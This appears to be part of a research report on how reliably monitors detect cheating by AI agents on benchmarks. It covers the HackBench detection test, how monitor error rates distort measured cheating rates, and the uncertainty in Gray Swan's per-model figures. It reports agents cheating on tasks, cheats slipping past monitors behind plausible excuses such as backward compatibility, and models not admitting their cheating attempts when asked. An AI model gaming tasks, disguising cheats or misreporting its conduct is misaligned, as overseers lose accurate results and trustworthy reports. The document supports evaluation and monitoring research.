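Unless a benchmark's tests detect cheating themselves, a person or program has to recognize it, which is difficult in long runs. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench, a test built at Meta from 169 records of agents doing machine-learning research. Cheating occurred naturally in 41 of the records, and a language model inserted it into the other 128. A typical record has 264 commands, only one of which is part of a cheat.

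A monitor has to list the exact commands involved in the cheating. Claude Opus 5 did best: on average, 70% of the commands it listed were correct, and it found 73% of the cheating commands. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures for each record before averaging, was 65%. GPT-5.6 Sol found nearly as many cheating commands, but only 55% of those it listed were correct.

These scores suggest that automatic counts of cheating contain substantial errors, but they aren't detection rates for whole runs. A monitor could notice that a run was suspicious and still pick the wrong command, and HackBench contains no honest runs, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

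The effect of such errors is easy to calculate. If a detector catches a share d of cheating runs and wrongly flags a share f of honest ones, a true rate t appears as

d · t + f · (1 − t).

For example, if d = 65% and f = 3%, a true rate of 5% appears as 6% and a true rate of 20% appears as 15%, so a fourfold difference between two models shrinks to 2.5-fold. A model that never cheats still appears to cheat 3% of the time, so this detector couldn't reliably distinguish the best models on any of these benchmarks.

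If d and f are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate. But d and f can vary with the task. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, Claude models used as monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheats on short problems but only 42% to 65% on software repairs. Some of the missed cheats came with a plausible excuse, such as keeping the code compatible with older versions.

A detector's error rates can also vary with the model, which is worse for rankings. For example, model A might cheat on 20% of runs and model B on 15%. If the detector catches 45% of A's cheats, which are subtler, and 65% of B's, and wrongly flags 3% of honest runs for both, A's measured rate is 11.4% and B's is 12.3%, so A appears to cheat less than B when it actually cheats more.

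Having a person check every flag, as Gabor and colleagues did for the coding agents, removes most false alarms but does not find cheats that were never flagged. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants known shortcuts in command-line tasks and records every use of them. Each recorded cheat is real, but agents may find other shortcuts, so the rates are lower bounds. Asking the model afterwards does not reliably reveal missed cheats either. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time.

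### How much Gray Swan's figures can show

Gray Swan defines a model's cheating rate as the average over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, each variant of a scenario ran five times. If each scenario had only one variant, each model would have 125 runs and every rate would be a multiple of 0.8 percentage points. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% and Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% are multiples of 0.8, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8% and the two Claude models' 4.1% are not. Some scenarios must therefore have had more than one variant, or the number of runs must have differed between scenarios. The total is probably somewhat above 125 runs per model.

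GPT-6.2 Astra's rate could come from a single cheating run, with one cheat in five runs of one scenario and none in the other 24 scenarios. If the 125 runs were independent, one cheat would be compatible with a true rate from 0.02% to 4.4%. GPT-6.2 Sol's rate of 1.1% is not meaningfully different from Astra's.

Five runs of the same scenario are unlikely to be independent, since a model that cheats once will probably cheat again. The formula for panels of judges with correlated errors applies here too. If the correlation between repeats is ρ, 125 runs are equivalent to about 125/(1 + 4ρ) independent ones. Scenarios in the same environment may also be alike. The table shows what this means for Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of 62.8%.

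| Assumption | Equivalent independent runs | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All runs are independent | 125 | 54% to 71% |
| Repeats have a correlation of 0.5 | 42 | 48% to 77% |
| Repeats always give the same result | 25 | 44% to 82% |
| All runs in an environment give the same result | 11 | 34% to 91% |

These ranges describe how the model might do on new scenarios of the same kind. The uncertainty is smaller for the same 25 scenarios, because only the variation between repeats matters.

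The gap between the top and bottom of the ranking remains even under the most pessimistic assumption, but smaller gaps may not. Grok 4.7, the second-worst model at 50.9%, is only 12 points better than Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the other end, a model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4.0%, so a single scenario could account for nearly the whole difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models. Publishing the results for each scenario, without its contents, would show whether it does.
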